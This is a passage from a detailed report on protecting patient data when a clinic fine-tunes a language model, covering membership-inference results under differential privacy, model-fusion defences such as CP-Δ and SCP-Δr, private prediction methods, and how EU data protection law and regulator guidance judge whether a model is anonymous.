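On this evidence, an ε of 8 almost completely stops an outsider who has only the public base model. Text that resembled the pretraining data leaked somewhat more at the same ε, even when the base model had not been trained on it. Leakage also depended on the fine-tuning method. On German Wikipedia at an ε of 8, the attack's AUC was 0.77 for LoRA, with a perplexity of 14.27, and 0.82 for full fine-tuning, with a slightly worse perplexity of 14.60.

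Chen and colleagues used only the base model as the reference and found much more leakage at the same ε. They fully fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on educational texts, with δ set to 0.00001.

| ε | Loss ratio, AUC | Window voting, AUC | Window voting, detected at 1% false positives | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.703 | 0.837 | 14.6% | 3.49 |
| 8 | 0.642 | 0.751 | 7.8% | 3.85 |
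| 4 | 0.591 | 0.674 | 4.2% | 4.68 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.561 | 1.9% | 4.77 |

The better attack explains part of the disagreement. At an ε of 8, window voting scored 0.109 higher than the loss ratio, a method similar to the base comparison that Marek and colleagues used. But even the loss ratio reached 0.642, well above their averages of 0.51 and 0.55. Chen and colleagues also used a larger model and texts of at least 512 tokens, while Marek and colleagues used chunks of 256. Both differences usually help an attacker.

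Size and length can't be the whole explanation, because the order was reversed when the models were trained without differential privacy. The base comparison then had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.97 in Marek and colleagues' experiments, while the loss ratio had only 0.703 in Chen and colleagues'. Marek and colleagues also chose the learning rate, batch size and number of passes (from 1 to 32) separately for each privacy level, so their private and non-private models differ in more than the noise. Some of the fall to 0.51 may come from gentler training.

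Neither result contradicts the guarantee, because an ε of 8 permits an AUC of up to 0.9997. The two experiments show that models with the same ε can leak very different amounts. Marek and colleagues' figures for the base are too reassuring for the clinic to rely on, because they come from simpler attacks than window voting.

### Scores above the theoretical maximum

At an ε of 0.1, differential privacy caps an attack's AUC at 0.525, but Marek and colleagues' shadow-model attack had average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64. Its highest single score was 0.80, for full fine-tuning on code. The cap rises to about 0.55 when adjusted for the fact that AUC compares two records within the same trained model, but the scores are still well above it.

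Several features of the audit could have raised them:

- **Choice of attack settings.** The team reported the best AUC from a search over settings, which favours the attacker. But the same attack with the base as its reference reached only 0.51, so the search probably adds very little.
- **Related chunks.** The guarantee covers one 256-token chunk, and a book or code file fills many. If several chunks from one source were always in or out together, their ε values would add up. It would take about six to permit an AUC of 0.64 and about 14 to permit 0.80. That is plausible for books and code but not for short chat dialogues, where three of the four methods still scored 0.62 or 0.63.
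- **The shadow model's own training data.** The team trained the shadow model on a different split of the same dataset. If that split also supplied the non-members for the test, the shadow model would give them a low loss because it had trained on them. The attack could then separate the two groups even if the target had seen neither.
- **A mistake in the noise or the accounting.** The true ε would then be larger than the stated one.

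Two results suggest that the attack was detecting something other than the target's training data. On books and code, the attack's AUC against full fine-tuning was slightly higher at an ε of 0.1 than at 8, even though training at 0.1 adds far more noise. At an ε of 0.1, the models from all 24 combinations of method and dataset also predicted held-out text worse than the base model did, so they had apparently learned little that an attacker could detect.

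Marek and colleagues mention the attacker's exact knowledge of the data split as an advantage, but they do not reconcile these scores with the cap, so the cause remains unknown. A useful check would be to run the attack on the untouched base model instead of the target. The base had no fine-tuning data to leak, so a score above 0.5 would have to come from the test itself.

Until someone runs that check, the shadow-model scores at an ε of 8 are also uncertain. They are below the cap, but the same flaw could have inflated them. This uncertainty weakens Marek and colleagues' advice to use an ε below 0.1, which is based partly on these scores.

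### One note or one patient

The guarantee protects individual records, as defined in the privacy accounting. Marek and colleagues counted each 256-token chunk as a record, so a 300-token clinical note would span two or three records. Sinha and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens, and some of their documents filled several sequences.

When one person contributes k records, that person's ε can be as high as k times the stated value, and δ grows too. A patient with a first appointment and six follow-ups has seven notes. If the clinic trains with an ε of 1 per note, the patient's ε may be as high as 7, so a positive result could raise the employer's 50% suspicion to 99.9%. To promise this patient an ε of 1, the clinic would need an ε of about 0.14 per note. It could also treat all of a patient's notes as one record and clip their combined gradient.

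Repeated text causes the same difficulty. VaultGemma's training mixture could include a document up to seven times, although most sources contributed fewer than three copies of each. Sinha and colleagues note that the guarantee applies to each copy of a repeated sequence separately. By the same rule, text that appeared seven times would have an ε of up to 14 instead of 2, so removing duplicates is still useful with differential privacy.

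Even a per-patient guarantee protects only the person whose name is on the record. If a mother's medical notes describe her son's drug use, and he isn't a patient, the clinic has to decide whether those notes also count as his. Software usually can't work this out from patient numbers.

### Facts about the whole dataset

Differential privacy allows a model to learn whatever remains true when one record is missing. If 60% of the clinic's 2,000 patients are women, removing one patient changes that share by at most 0.03 percentage points, so an attacker may still be able to infer the percentage.

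*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can estimate the share of patients in the training data who are female. The attacker prompts the fine-tuned model for many outputs, labels each one by whether the patient is female, and uses the resulting share as the estimate. In another version, the attacker trains shadow models on data with known shares to learn how the share affects the frequency of particular words. Citing earlier research, the paper says that differential privacy gives limited protection against such attacks.

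Huang and colleagues propose training the finished model further so that its outputs match a share the developer chooses, such as a public statistic. They report that this works against both kinds of attack and keeps the model useful. But the method has no guarantee, and the developer has to know in advance which fact to hide.

Samples from the model could also reveal that every note came from the addiction service. A small ε would still limit what an employer could learn about whether a particular employee's note was included. It would not prevent the mistaken inference about Jane Doe's smoking, because someone could draw the same inference from a model trained without her note.

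### Data already in the base model

Private fine-tuning adds no protection for text the base saw in pretraining. If a patient's letter had leaked onto the web and into the pretraining data, the base may be able to reproduce it, and the noise the clinic adds during fine-tuning won't remove that ability. Marek and colleagues tested 505 sequences that a Pythia model was known to have memorised. After private fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model often still reproduced more than 460 of them. Prefix tuning, which trains extra inputs to the model instead of its weights, lowered the number to about 430 at an ε of 0.1.

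Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. They propose making pretraining private as well. They prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and detected no case where it reproduced the next 50, even allowing for small changes. Every non-private Gemma model they compared it with had memorised a detectable amount. A clinic could fine-tune VaultGemma privately. Differential privacy would then cover both pretraining and fine-tuning, but not the tokeniser, which Google built without it.

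### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma shows how much private pretraining currently lowers a model's performance. The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of a non-private Gemma model of the same size and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
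| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe, rather than from privacy. The large drop in accuracy on trivia fits Feldman's argument that accuracy on rare cases requires memorisation, since many trivia facts appear in only a few documents.

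The clinic would avoid most of this loss by starting from an ordinary public base and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. The risk is that the noise would wipe out the improvement from fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues describe the rise in perplexity from 3.49 to 4.77 at an ε of 1 as modest, but their base model's perplexity was probably about 4.86 before any fine-tuning. On that estimate, private fine-tuning kept about 70% of the improvement at an ε of 8, 11% at an ε of 4 and 6% at an ε of 1. The model trained at an ε of 1 was hard to attack mainly because it had learned almost nothing from fine-tuning. Better settings might have preserved more of the improvement.

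LoRA at a rank of 64, which has no privacy guarantee, had nearly the same AUC under window voting as the private model at an ε of 8, and a slightly lower perplexity. The guarantee at an ε of 8 is so weak that, on this evidence, the clinic would gain hardly anything by choosing the private model over LoRA. The clinic could also combine the two methods.

In Marek and colleagues' experiments, how much differential privacy reduced the improvement in loss depended heavily on the text. With full fine-tuning at an ε of 8, their model kept 58% of the improvement on chat dialogues but only 3% on German Wikipedia. They chose settings that gave the different methods similar losses, so better results may be possible.

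Perplexity also doesn't capture some kinds of harm from differential privacy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on tampered base models, differential privacy sharply reduced accuracy on a mathematics test. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) concerns another possible harm, invented facts, which would be dangerous in a discharge letter.

### Why small datasets suffer most

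The program adds noise once per batch, whatever the batch's size, so larger batches dilute it. For a model with d trainable weights, the noise has a typical length of σC√d. With a billion weights and VaultGemma's multiplier of 0.614, that is about 19,400 times the clipping limit, C. The table shows this length divided by the batch size, compared with C, which is also the maximum length of the average clipped gradient.

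| Trainable weights | Batch size | Typical length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (full training) | 518,000 | 0.04 × C |
| 1 billion (full training) | 64 | 304 × C |
| 1 million (LoRA) | 64 | 9.6 × C |
| 1 million (LoRA) | 2,000 | 0.3 × C |

Noise points in random directions and partly cancels out over many steps, so training can succeed even when the noise is longer than the gradient. Still, the figures show why private pretraining needs very large batches. Sinha and colleagues used 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, and shortened their sequences to 1,024 tokens partly so they could use larger batches. The figures also show why LoRA suits private fine-tuning, since the program has to add noise to far fewer weights.

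Computing time is a minor obstacle for the clinic. Marek and colleagues needed 5 to 16 minutes on a single graphics processor to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter model privately with LoRA, and 18 to 20 minutes for full fine-tuning. The shortage of notes is harder to overcome. The clinic could put all 2,000 in every batch, as in the last row, but it would lose the protection that comes from random batches and would need a larger noise multiplier to reach the same ε. Pooling notes with other clinics would further reduce the effect of the noise, provided the clinics could agree on who trains the model and sees the notes.

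## Combining models at answer time to limit the probability gap

The clinic could train normally, without adding noise, and limit the gap between the fine-tuned model's probabilities and the base model's each time the tool answers. This takes at least two fine-tuned models, each trained on different notes. If only one of them gives a continuation a high probability, the continuation probably comes from a particular record. Combining the models' probabilities can then make that continuation less likely to appear in the answer.

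### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed this idea to stop models from copying protected works. For any text C in the training data, let safe_C be a model trained without it. In the strictest version of their definition, a deployed model p is k-near access-free if, for every C, every prompt x and every output y,

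p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

If k is 3, the deployed model is at most eight times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. A safe model that has never seen a long passage has almost no chance of writing it word for word, so the deployed model is also very unlikely to do so.

Training a separate safe model for each of 2,000 notes would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues therefore split the data into two halves and train one model on each. If no record is in both halves, one of the two models is always safe for it. Their method, CP-Δ, gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales:

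p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z

Z is the sum of all the minimums, so the combined probability is at most 1/Z times either model's probability. The more the two models agree, the closer this factor is to 1.

In the ideal case, each model writes its own memorised text half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. Each model gives the other's memorised text zero probability, so the combined model never writes either text. Combining the models requires no noise and works with any training method.

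The definition restricts only what the model outputs, so its weights could contain every note in full. Vyas and colleagues state that their tools do not address privacy. They explain that a few leaked bits, such as a diagnosis, can be a serious breach of privacy but are too few to infringe copyright.

### Why the minimum can fail

Segal and colleagues, who adapted the approach to private fine-tuning data, give an example with a single digit. One model has memorised a record in which the next digit is 0. It gives 0 a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine digits 0.01. The other model has not seen the record and gives every digit 0.10. Taking the smaller probability for each digit leaves 0.10 for the 0 and 0.01 for each of the others, which add up to 0.19. Dividing by 0.19 gives the memorised digit a probability of 0.53. The 0 still gets most of the probability after rescaling because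 memorising it also lowered the probabilities of the other nine digits.

They avoid this with relative probabilities, which divide each probability by the geometric mean of all the model's probabilities. For the first model, this mean is 0.0157, so the 0 has a relative probability of 58 and each other digit has 0.64. For the second model, every digit has a relative probability of 1. The minimum is now 1 for the 0 and 0.64 for each of the other nine digits, and rescaling gives the 0 a probability of only 0.15.

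| | Memorised digit | Each other digit |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the record | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Model trained without it | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Minimum of ordinary probabilities | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Minimum of relative probabilities | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The ten-digit vocabulary exaggerates the probability gap that remains after combining. With 32,000 tokens, one spike barely moves the geometric mean, so the combined probability would almost equal the safe model's if the models differed in nothing else. But in the example, 0 is still the most likely digit under both methods, so an attacker who could read the probabilities, or sample the same position often enough, would pick it.

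### How the public base helps the defender

Real fine-tuning changes far more than one token. Segal and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B models whose training sets differed by 100 records. Even when they ignored 1,024 tokens per prompt, one prompt in ten had some other token whose relative probability differed about eightfold or more. Each such difference loosens the bound. They suspected that most of these changes hardly affect what the model writes, and designed a method, SCP-Δr, that discards them. For each token of the answer, it works as follows:

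1. The two fine-tuned models and the public base each compute their probabilities, and the program converts all three sets to relative probabilities.
2. For each fine-tuned model, the program scores every token. The score is the token's probability multiplied by the logarithm of how much fine-tuning raised its relative probability.
3. The program keeps the ten highest-scoring tokens and resets all the others to the base's relative probabilities, with a slight rescaling.
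4. It takes the lower of the two resulting values for each token, rescales these so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token.

Suppose the note about the wrist broken on the ferry is in the first half of the clinic's data. After "broke a wrist on the", the first model gives "ferry" a high probability, so the token remains after the third step. The second model wasn't trained on the note, so taking the minimum brings the probability of "ferry" back to about the base model's level. A token can end up well above its base level only if both models raised its probability, as they would for the clinic's usual abbreviations. The method is therefore meant to keep the general patterns that both models learned and remove the effect of any single note.

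### The bound on the likelihood ratio

Segal and colleagues also limit what an attacker can gain by comparing the combined model with a reference. Let r₁ be the combined model, and let r₀ be a reference built in the same way, except that the half containing the target record was trained without it. For a token y that the method resets to the base's value in both of the reference's component models,

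r₁(y | x) / r₀(y | x) ≤ 1.053 × t₁ / t₀

Here t₁ and t₀ are the geometric means of the probabilities that r₁ and r₀ give to all tokens. Their ratio should usually be close to 1 because taking the minimum removes most spikes, but this is not a proven limit. The bound is looser for tokens that the method keeps.

The underlying near access-freeness bound also became much smaller in practice. On abstracts of mathematics papers, using relative probabilities with resetting, the combined model's probabilities could exceed those of its components by a factor of at most 1.004 for 99% of prompts. The factor was 2.7 without resetting and about 109,000 with CP-Δ. The comparison is approximate because the CP-Δ figure refers to ordinary probabilities and the other two to relative ones.

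All of this assumes that at least one of the two halves of the data contains neither the target record nor a close equivalent. Treating the bound as a limit on the best possible attack also requires assuming the idealised account of training in which the likelihood ratio is the best test.

The bound applies to one token at a time, but membership inference can use a whole note, and the per-token ratios multiply. If the ratio reached 1.053 at every token of a 300-token note, the ratio for the whole note would be about 5 million. Real ratios should mostly be far lower, but Segal and colleagues tested text extraction, not whether attackers could tell that a whole note was in the training data.

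### Results on memorised identity numbers

In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and StarCoder 7B, a code model, on 3,000 records per half, with 50 passes over the data to encourage memorisation. One dataset paired invented names with random ten-digit ID numbers. The attacker supplied a name and asked for the number one digit at a time. The last two columns of the table cover the mathematics abstracts, showing how often the attacker guessed the next token of a training abstract and how often the model correctly predicted the next token of a new one.

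| Method | Whole IDs recovered | Average digits recovered | Training tokens guessed | Accuracy on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no protection | 73% | 7.4 | 84% | 47% |
| CP-Δ | 15% | 2.4 | 69% | 50% |
| CP-Δ with geometric means | 34% | 4.1 | 77% | 51% |
| CP-Fuse | 34% | 4.1 | 77% | 48% |
| Relative probabilities only | 6% | 1.9 | 50% | 50% |
| SCP-Δr with a constant base | 5% | 1.8 | 49% | 49% |
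| SCP-Δr with the public base | Under 0.1% | 0.43 | 46% | 50% |

Earlier methods of this kind therefore still revealed between 6% and 34% of the IDs. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) describes CP-Fuse, which keeps the text written so far about equally likely under both models. This balancing does not affect the first token of an answer, so an attacker can avoid it by requesting one token at a time. That is why CP-Fuse did no better than the geometric-mean version of CP-Δ.

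Comparing the two versions of SCP-Δr shows how much the public base contributes. The constant base gives every token the same probability in all contexts, so a digit is no more likely after "ID:" than anywhere else. The method therefore treats digits there as important changes and keeps them. The real base already gives digits a high probability after "ID:", so the method usually resets them.

The combined model still leaked some memorised information. An attacker recovered an average of 0.43 digits per ID in the training data, compared with 0.12 for other IDs. If the success rate was the same for every digit, the attacker guessed about 30% of digits correctly instead of 10%. The attacker also correctly guessed 46% of tokens in training abstracts, compared with 38% in new abstracts when attacking the unprotected model. Part of that gap may reflect better general prediction, since the combined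 model was also slightly more accurate on new text.

The protection caused no measured loss of accuracy, but the unprotected model used for comparison is a weak baseline. It was trained on only half the data, for far more passes than a developer would normally make. A single model trained on all 6,000 records for a normal number of passes might have been more accurate.

### What the clinic would have to accept

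Doctors copy notes forward, so a random split would put near-copies of the same text in both halves, and both models would give that text a high probability. The clinic should keep all of a patient's notes in the same half. Small mistakes in the split may not defeat the method, since Segal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which similar methods still worked with as much as a third of the data shared. Vyas and colleagues extend their approach to texts that appear in several records, but this extension needs more than two models.

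Rare cases are harder to handle. If only one of the clinic's patients had a certain disease, only one model learned from that case, and taking the minimum discards much of what it learned. Feldman's argument about one-off examples predicts this loss.

Each answer also requires running three models, although they can run at the same time. Their weights must stay secret, because anyone who has the model trained on the ferry note can query it directly. This means the method cannot protect a model that people download. The tests used models from 2023 that are small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to larger models, which often memorise more.

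### Cohen's objection

Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-free models can still copy their training data word for word. One proof uses the rescaling in CP-Δ. If the first model in the digit example were certain of the 0, the minimum for every other digit would be zero. Rescaling would then give the 0 a probability of 1 in the combined model, even though the other model gave it only 0.10. Cohen constructs a training method that has the same effect for whole works whenever a prompt describes their ideas. The result is consistent with the original theorem because the permitted factor, 1/Z, becomes very large for exactly those prompts.

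The other proof holds even when k is small and fixed. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 55% of the time if a hidden bit of the training data is 1, and 45% of the time if it is 0. A safe model answers "yes" half the time, so k is only 0.14. After 1,000 answers, the majority reveals the bit with more than 99% reliability. An attacker can repeat this for every bit to recover the whole dataset. The leak grows with the number of answers because the guarantee limits each answer separately.

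Both proofs use models designed to leak, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still protect people in many natural settings. Vyas and colleagues do not appear to have replied directly. Segal and colleagues answer part of the first objection by making the per-token bound much smaller, but they do not show that the total stays small over many queries.

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) comes closest to addressing repeated queries, but it first shows that the problem can arise within a single answer. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) combines a safe model with a more capable one that may have memorised protected text, and limits how far the result can move from the safe model. In that paper's setting, the limit for a 200-token answer is 600 nats (units of the natural logarithm), while the safe model's total loss on a typical 50-token protected passage is about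 160 nats. A limit larger than this loss allows the combined model to write the passage with certainty, so the guarantee does not rule out copying it.

Vijayavallabh instead proposes drawing n complete drafts from the safe model and showing the user one of them. The user is then at most n times as likely to see any given answer as the safe model is to generate it, regardless of the answer's length or how the system chooses among the drafts. Over m answers, the factor is at most nᵐ. With 64 drafts per answer, the bound still limits the reproduction of a typical passage after 38 answers.

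The clinic could have the public base model draft 64 letters and use the fine-tuned model only to choose the best one. This would make copying a private note very unlikely, although the choice might still reveal something about the training data. The chosen letter would also be no better than the best of the base model's drafts, and the clinic fine-tuned its model to get better letters.

### Mixing with the public model under differential privacy

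Private prediction handles repeated queries by adding up the privacy loss from every token the tool releases. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) introduced one such method, PMixED. The researchers split the private data into 80 parts and trained a LoRA adapter on each. For every new token, PMixED selects each adapter with 3% probability, mixes each selected adapter's probabilities with the public model's, averages the mixtures and draws a token from the result. About 9% of the time it selects no adapter and uses the public model alone.

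The mixing limits how much any part of the data can affect the answer. If an adapter gives "ferry" a probability of 0.3 and the public model gives it 0.01, a mixture with a 10% private share gives it 0.039. The program uses the largest private share that the privacy budget allows.

With an ε of 8, PMixED lowered GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 38.63 to 31.95, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 25.11. PMixED achieved about 44% of fine-tuning's improvement in loss, and did slightly better than training with differential privacy at the same ε. Its guarantee covers a whole part of the data, so the clinic could protect each patient by keeping all of that patient's notes in one part.

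However, this budget covered only 1,024 tokens, or about three letters of 300 tokens. Allowing 8,192 tokens, still only enough for 27 letters, raised perplexity by 1.6. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that once the budget is used up, the tool must stop answering or let the guarantee weaken with each new token. A model trained with differential privacy uses its privacy budget only during training and can then answer indefinitely.

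The public model can also be a poor source of protection. *Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that the public model often gives most tokens almost no probability. If a private model gives one of those tokens a high probability, mixing in a little of that model moves the result far from the public model. The method therefore has to stay close to the public model and loses much of the benefit of fine-tuning.

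*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) describes a way to answer far more queries. The method trains 128 adapters, each on half of the data, with every record in exactly 64 of the halves, and secretly chooses one adapter to answer. At each token, the public model proposes 200 candidates and every adapter votes for one. The method adds noise to the chosen adapter's vote only where the adapters disagree. When each adapter voted for its most likely candidate, all 128 agreed at 83% of positions.

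On GPT-2, the method kept 74% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. After a million tokens, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the chosen adapter's half can reach at most 51.08%. Under equally strict limits, PMixED kept at most 56% of its possible gain, falling to at most 3% by a million tokens. Running all 128 adapters together took about five times as long as running one model.

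This guarantee hides which half of the data the chosen adapter trained on. It does not limit what an employer can learn about whether an employee's note was among the clinic's 2,000. It also doesn't stop the tool from revealing text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted memorised strings in some of the adapters and found a setting at which an attacker could not tell whether the chosen adapter had memorised a string. The tool produced the string about equally often either way. A patient whose note was revealed this way would gain little from the attacker's uncertainty about which adapter had memorised it.

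## What data protection law and technical standards ask developers to show

Some of these methods limit copying and others limit membership inference, but a regulator may ask about both. Under European Union law, if the fine-tuned model itself counts as personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever someone shares or runs the model. The clinic then needs a legal basis for each use and has to respect patients' rights, such as the right to erasure. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model, although it still applied to the training.

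### The European test for an anonymous model

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, does not accept that a file of weights is anonymous just because it contains no readable names. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read.

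Models designed to give out information about the people in their training data are never anonymous. One of the Board's examples is a model fine-tuned to imitate a person's voice. The clinic's drafting tool would also count if doctors could ask it for information it had memorized about a named patient, but not if it instead took the patient's history from the doctor's request.

Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

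- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

The Board says the likelihood must be "insignificant" for every person in the data, so a low average is not enough. The model in the earlier example would fail because it exposed 20 of 2,000 notes, even though it hid the rest.

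The Board cites two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice instead of setting a numerical limit. In the older one, *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the Court treated the risk of identification as insignificant if the law prohibits identification, or if it is practically impossible because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. This standard concerns an attacker's effort, whereas most of the experiments report error rates. Extraction results are easier to convert into effort. An attacker making 100 requests a day needs less than a day for a 95% chance of seeing a continuation with a probability of 0.1, but about 82 years, which looks disproportionate, for one with a probability of 0.000001.

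Regulators must consider every means that the developer "or another person" is reasonably likely to use. Another person can be someone who was never supposed to have access, such as someone who steals the weights. Relevant factors include how unusual the records are, what other information an attacker could get, how much time and money that would take, and how attack methods are developing.

It is less clear whether a successful membership test alone makes a model personal data. The EDPB says membership inference is possible in realistic scenarios and lists it among the attacks developers might test. But a positive result is revealing mainly when the training records share a sensitive trait. If the records came from all of a clinic's patients, someone who already has a patient's note may learn almost nothing new.

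### What a downloadable base changes

A regulator may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, because a public model is open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods. Restricting access is not enough, because the EDPB also wants the assessment to cover direct access to the model, and an output filter does not stop someone who has the weights.

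The factors in the Board's test for anonymity cover public base models, although the test does not mention them. The base is additional information that helps an attacker, who can get it with one download. If the clinic publishes its weights, it should assume that attackers will compare them with the base. In one Llama-2 experiment, the error-position score detected nearly half the members at a 1% false positive rate, a likelihood that would be hard to call insignificant.

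A membership test needs the text of one of the clinic's notes. Most people don't have that text, but some insurers, employers and former staff do, and they are also the most likely to have a reason to run the test. Extraction by repeated sampling doesn't require a complete note.

Keeping the model behind a text-only tool gives the clinic a better case, but it may not be enough. A text-only attack still detected about a fifth of the members in one medical chat model at a 1% false positive rate. Without strong evidence to the contrary, the clinic would be wise to treat its model as personal data. Differential privacy could supply that evidence, and the Board tells regulators to check for such techniques, but it doesn't say how small ε must be.

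### The French regulator's method

The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, turns the European test into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The developer first looks for signs that a model may have memorised personal data. They include:

- rare or duplicated records
- many parameters for the amount of training data
- fine-tuning on personal data
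- training without a guarantee such as differential privacy
- published attacks on similar models

The clinic's model shows all of these. If the clinic fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a million tokens, the model would have 7,000 trainable weights per token. With LoRA and 10 million trainable weights, it would have ten per token.

In most cases the developer then has to attack the model, starting with the easiest methods. In one CNIL example, which closely matches the clinic, a hospital trains a language model on public text, then fine-tunes it on medical reports from which it has removed direct identifiers. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that simple attacks would also extract the medical data, or it can measure that risk separately with stronger attacks. The base model can serve as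 a control for the stronger attacks.

A developer whose model fails the test can instead build it into a system that prevents users from reaching the weights, restricts access and alters the outputs. If attacks on the whole system show an insignificant likelihood of extraction, use of that system may fall outside the GDPR, even though the model inside remains personal data. Contracts that forbid attacks can support but not replace these measures.

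The CNIL also recommends repeating the analysis as attacks improve. If someone extracts personal data, the developer may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, and the CNIL can require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. A developer may escape liability if it did a sufficient analysis and an unforeseeable advance later made the extraction possible. It would struggle to argue that an attack comparing its model with the public base was unforeseeable, since researchers have been publishing such attacks for years.

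### Who must be able to identify the patient

Someone who receives a model may be unable to identify patients from it even when others can. The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key.

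The Court held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Because the agency held the key and could still identify the people in the data, its duty to tell them who would receive their data applied whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The case was about written comments, so applying it to model weights takes some extrapolation. The clinic is in the agency's position because it holds the original notes and can identify its patients. A stranger who downloads the model might be in Deloitte's position. But the Court also said that people remain identifiable if a recipient could reasonably identify them by cross-checking against other data. Publishing the model would make the weights available to employers and insurers who have such data. The ruling therefore helps a clinic that shares its model with one carefully chosen partner much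 more than a clinic that publishes it.

### The proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the digital omnibus. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that, under the proposal, data would not necessarily have been personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. This change could have helped a developer argue that its model was anonymous in the hands of most recipients.

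According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected because they wanted the definition to state what personal data is instead of what it is not. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when coded data stops being personal.

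The member states sided with them. The position that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026) keeps the existing definition and adds rules on replacing names with codes. A Council of the EU (2026) working paper from March proposed guidelines on when such data "may no longer constitute personal data for certain entities", which resembles the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*.

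The Council would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that companies could rely on their legitimate interests to do so, and people would have a right to object. The Council's text also allows some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards. These provisions cover permission to train, not whether the finished model contains personal data, so a clinic with permission to use its notes could still produce a model that falls under the GDPR.

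None of the proposed GDPR changes had become law by early December 2026. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can only begin after that. In *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (19 November 2026), the French human rights league LDH and other groups were still urging lawmakers to reject the weaker protections. For now, the clinic has to work with the current definition and the Board's test.

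### What the guidance asks developers to write down

The EDPB wants a developer's records to cover the measures taken to reduce identification, the kinds of attacker considered, and who tested the model, when, how and with what results. It also suggests recording the ratio of training data to parameters. If a regulator can't confirm from these records that the measures work, it may conclude that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability rule. The CNIL asks for much the same records and adds that developers should consider attackers ranging from the weakest to the strongest.

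Two publications from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) help make such records precise. NIST SP 800-226, finalized in March 2025, explains how to evaluate differential privacy claims. It pairs ε with the unit of privacy, which is what the guarantee protects, such as one record or one person, so the clinic's records should state whether its ε covers a note or a patient. The publication also covers security and access to the raw data, because a guarantee about the finished model is of little use if someone can copy the original notes.

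NIST AI 100-2 provides common terms for privacy attacks, including data reconstruction, membership inference and property inference, which targets facts about the whole dataset. It also classifies attackers by their knowledge, from white-box (full knowledge of the system) to black-box (little beyond the ability to query it). An attacker who has the full weights of the base model but can only query the fine-tuned model falls between the two. The clinic should therefore list what the attacker has instead of relying on a label.

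All four documents are guidance. The EDPB addressed its opinion to regulators, who must still judge each case. The opinion's list of measures is neither compulsory nor complete. The CNIL's sheet recommends a method, and NIST's publications are voluntary for private organisations. But the GDPR itself is binding, so a clinic that ignores the guidance needs another way to show that it complies with the regulation.

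### Designing an audit before release

A credible audit should use the exact base model the clinic started from, because an attacker can use it too. It should report the share of members detected at a low false positive rate. It should also use the newest attacks, because the plain loss test would have missed nearly all the leakage that the error-position score found in Llama-2. In June 2025, the CNIL and French partners, including the national cybersecurity agency, announced a project to build a privacy-auditing tool for AI models (*PANAME*, 2025). The tool may eventually make such tests easier for a small clinic to run.

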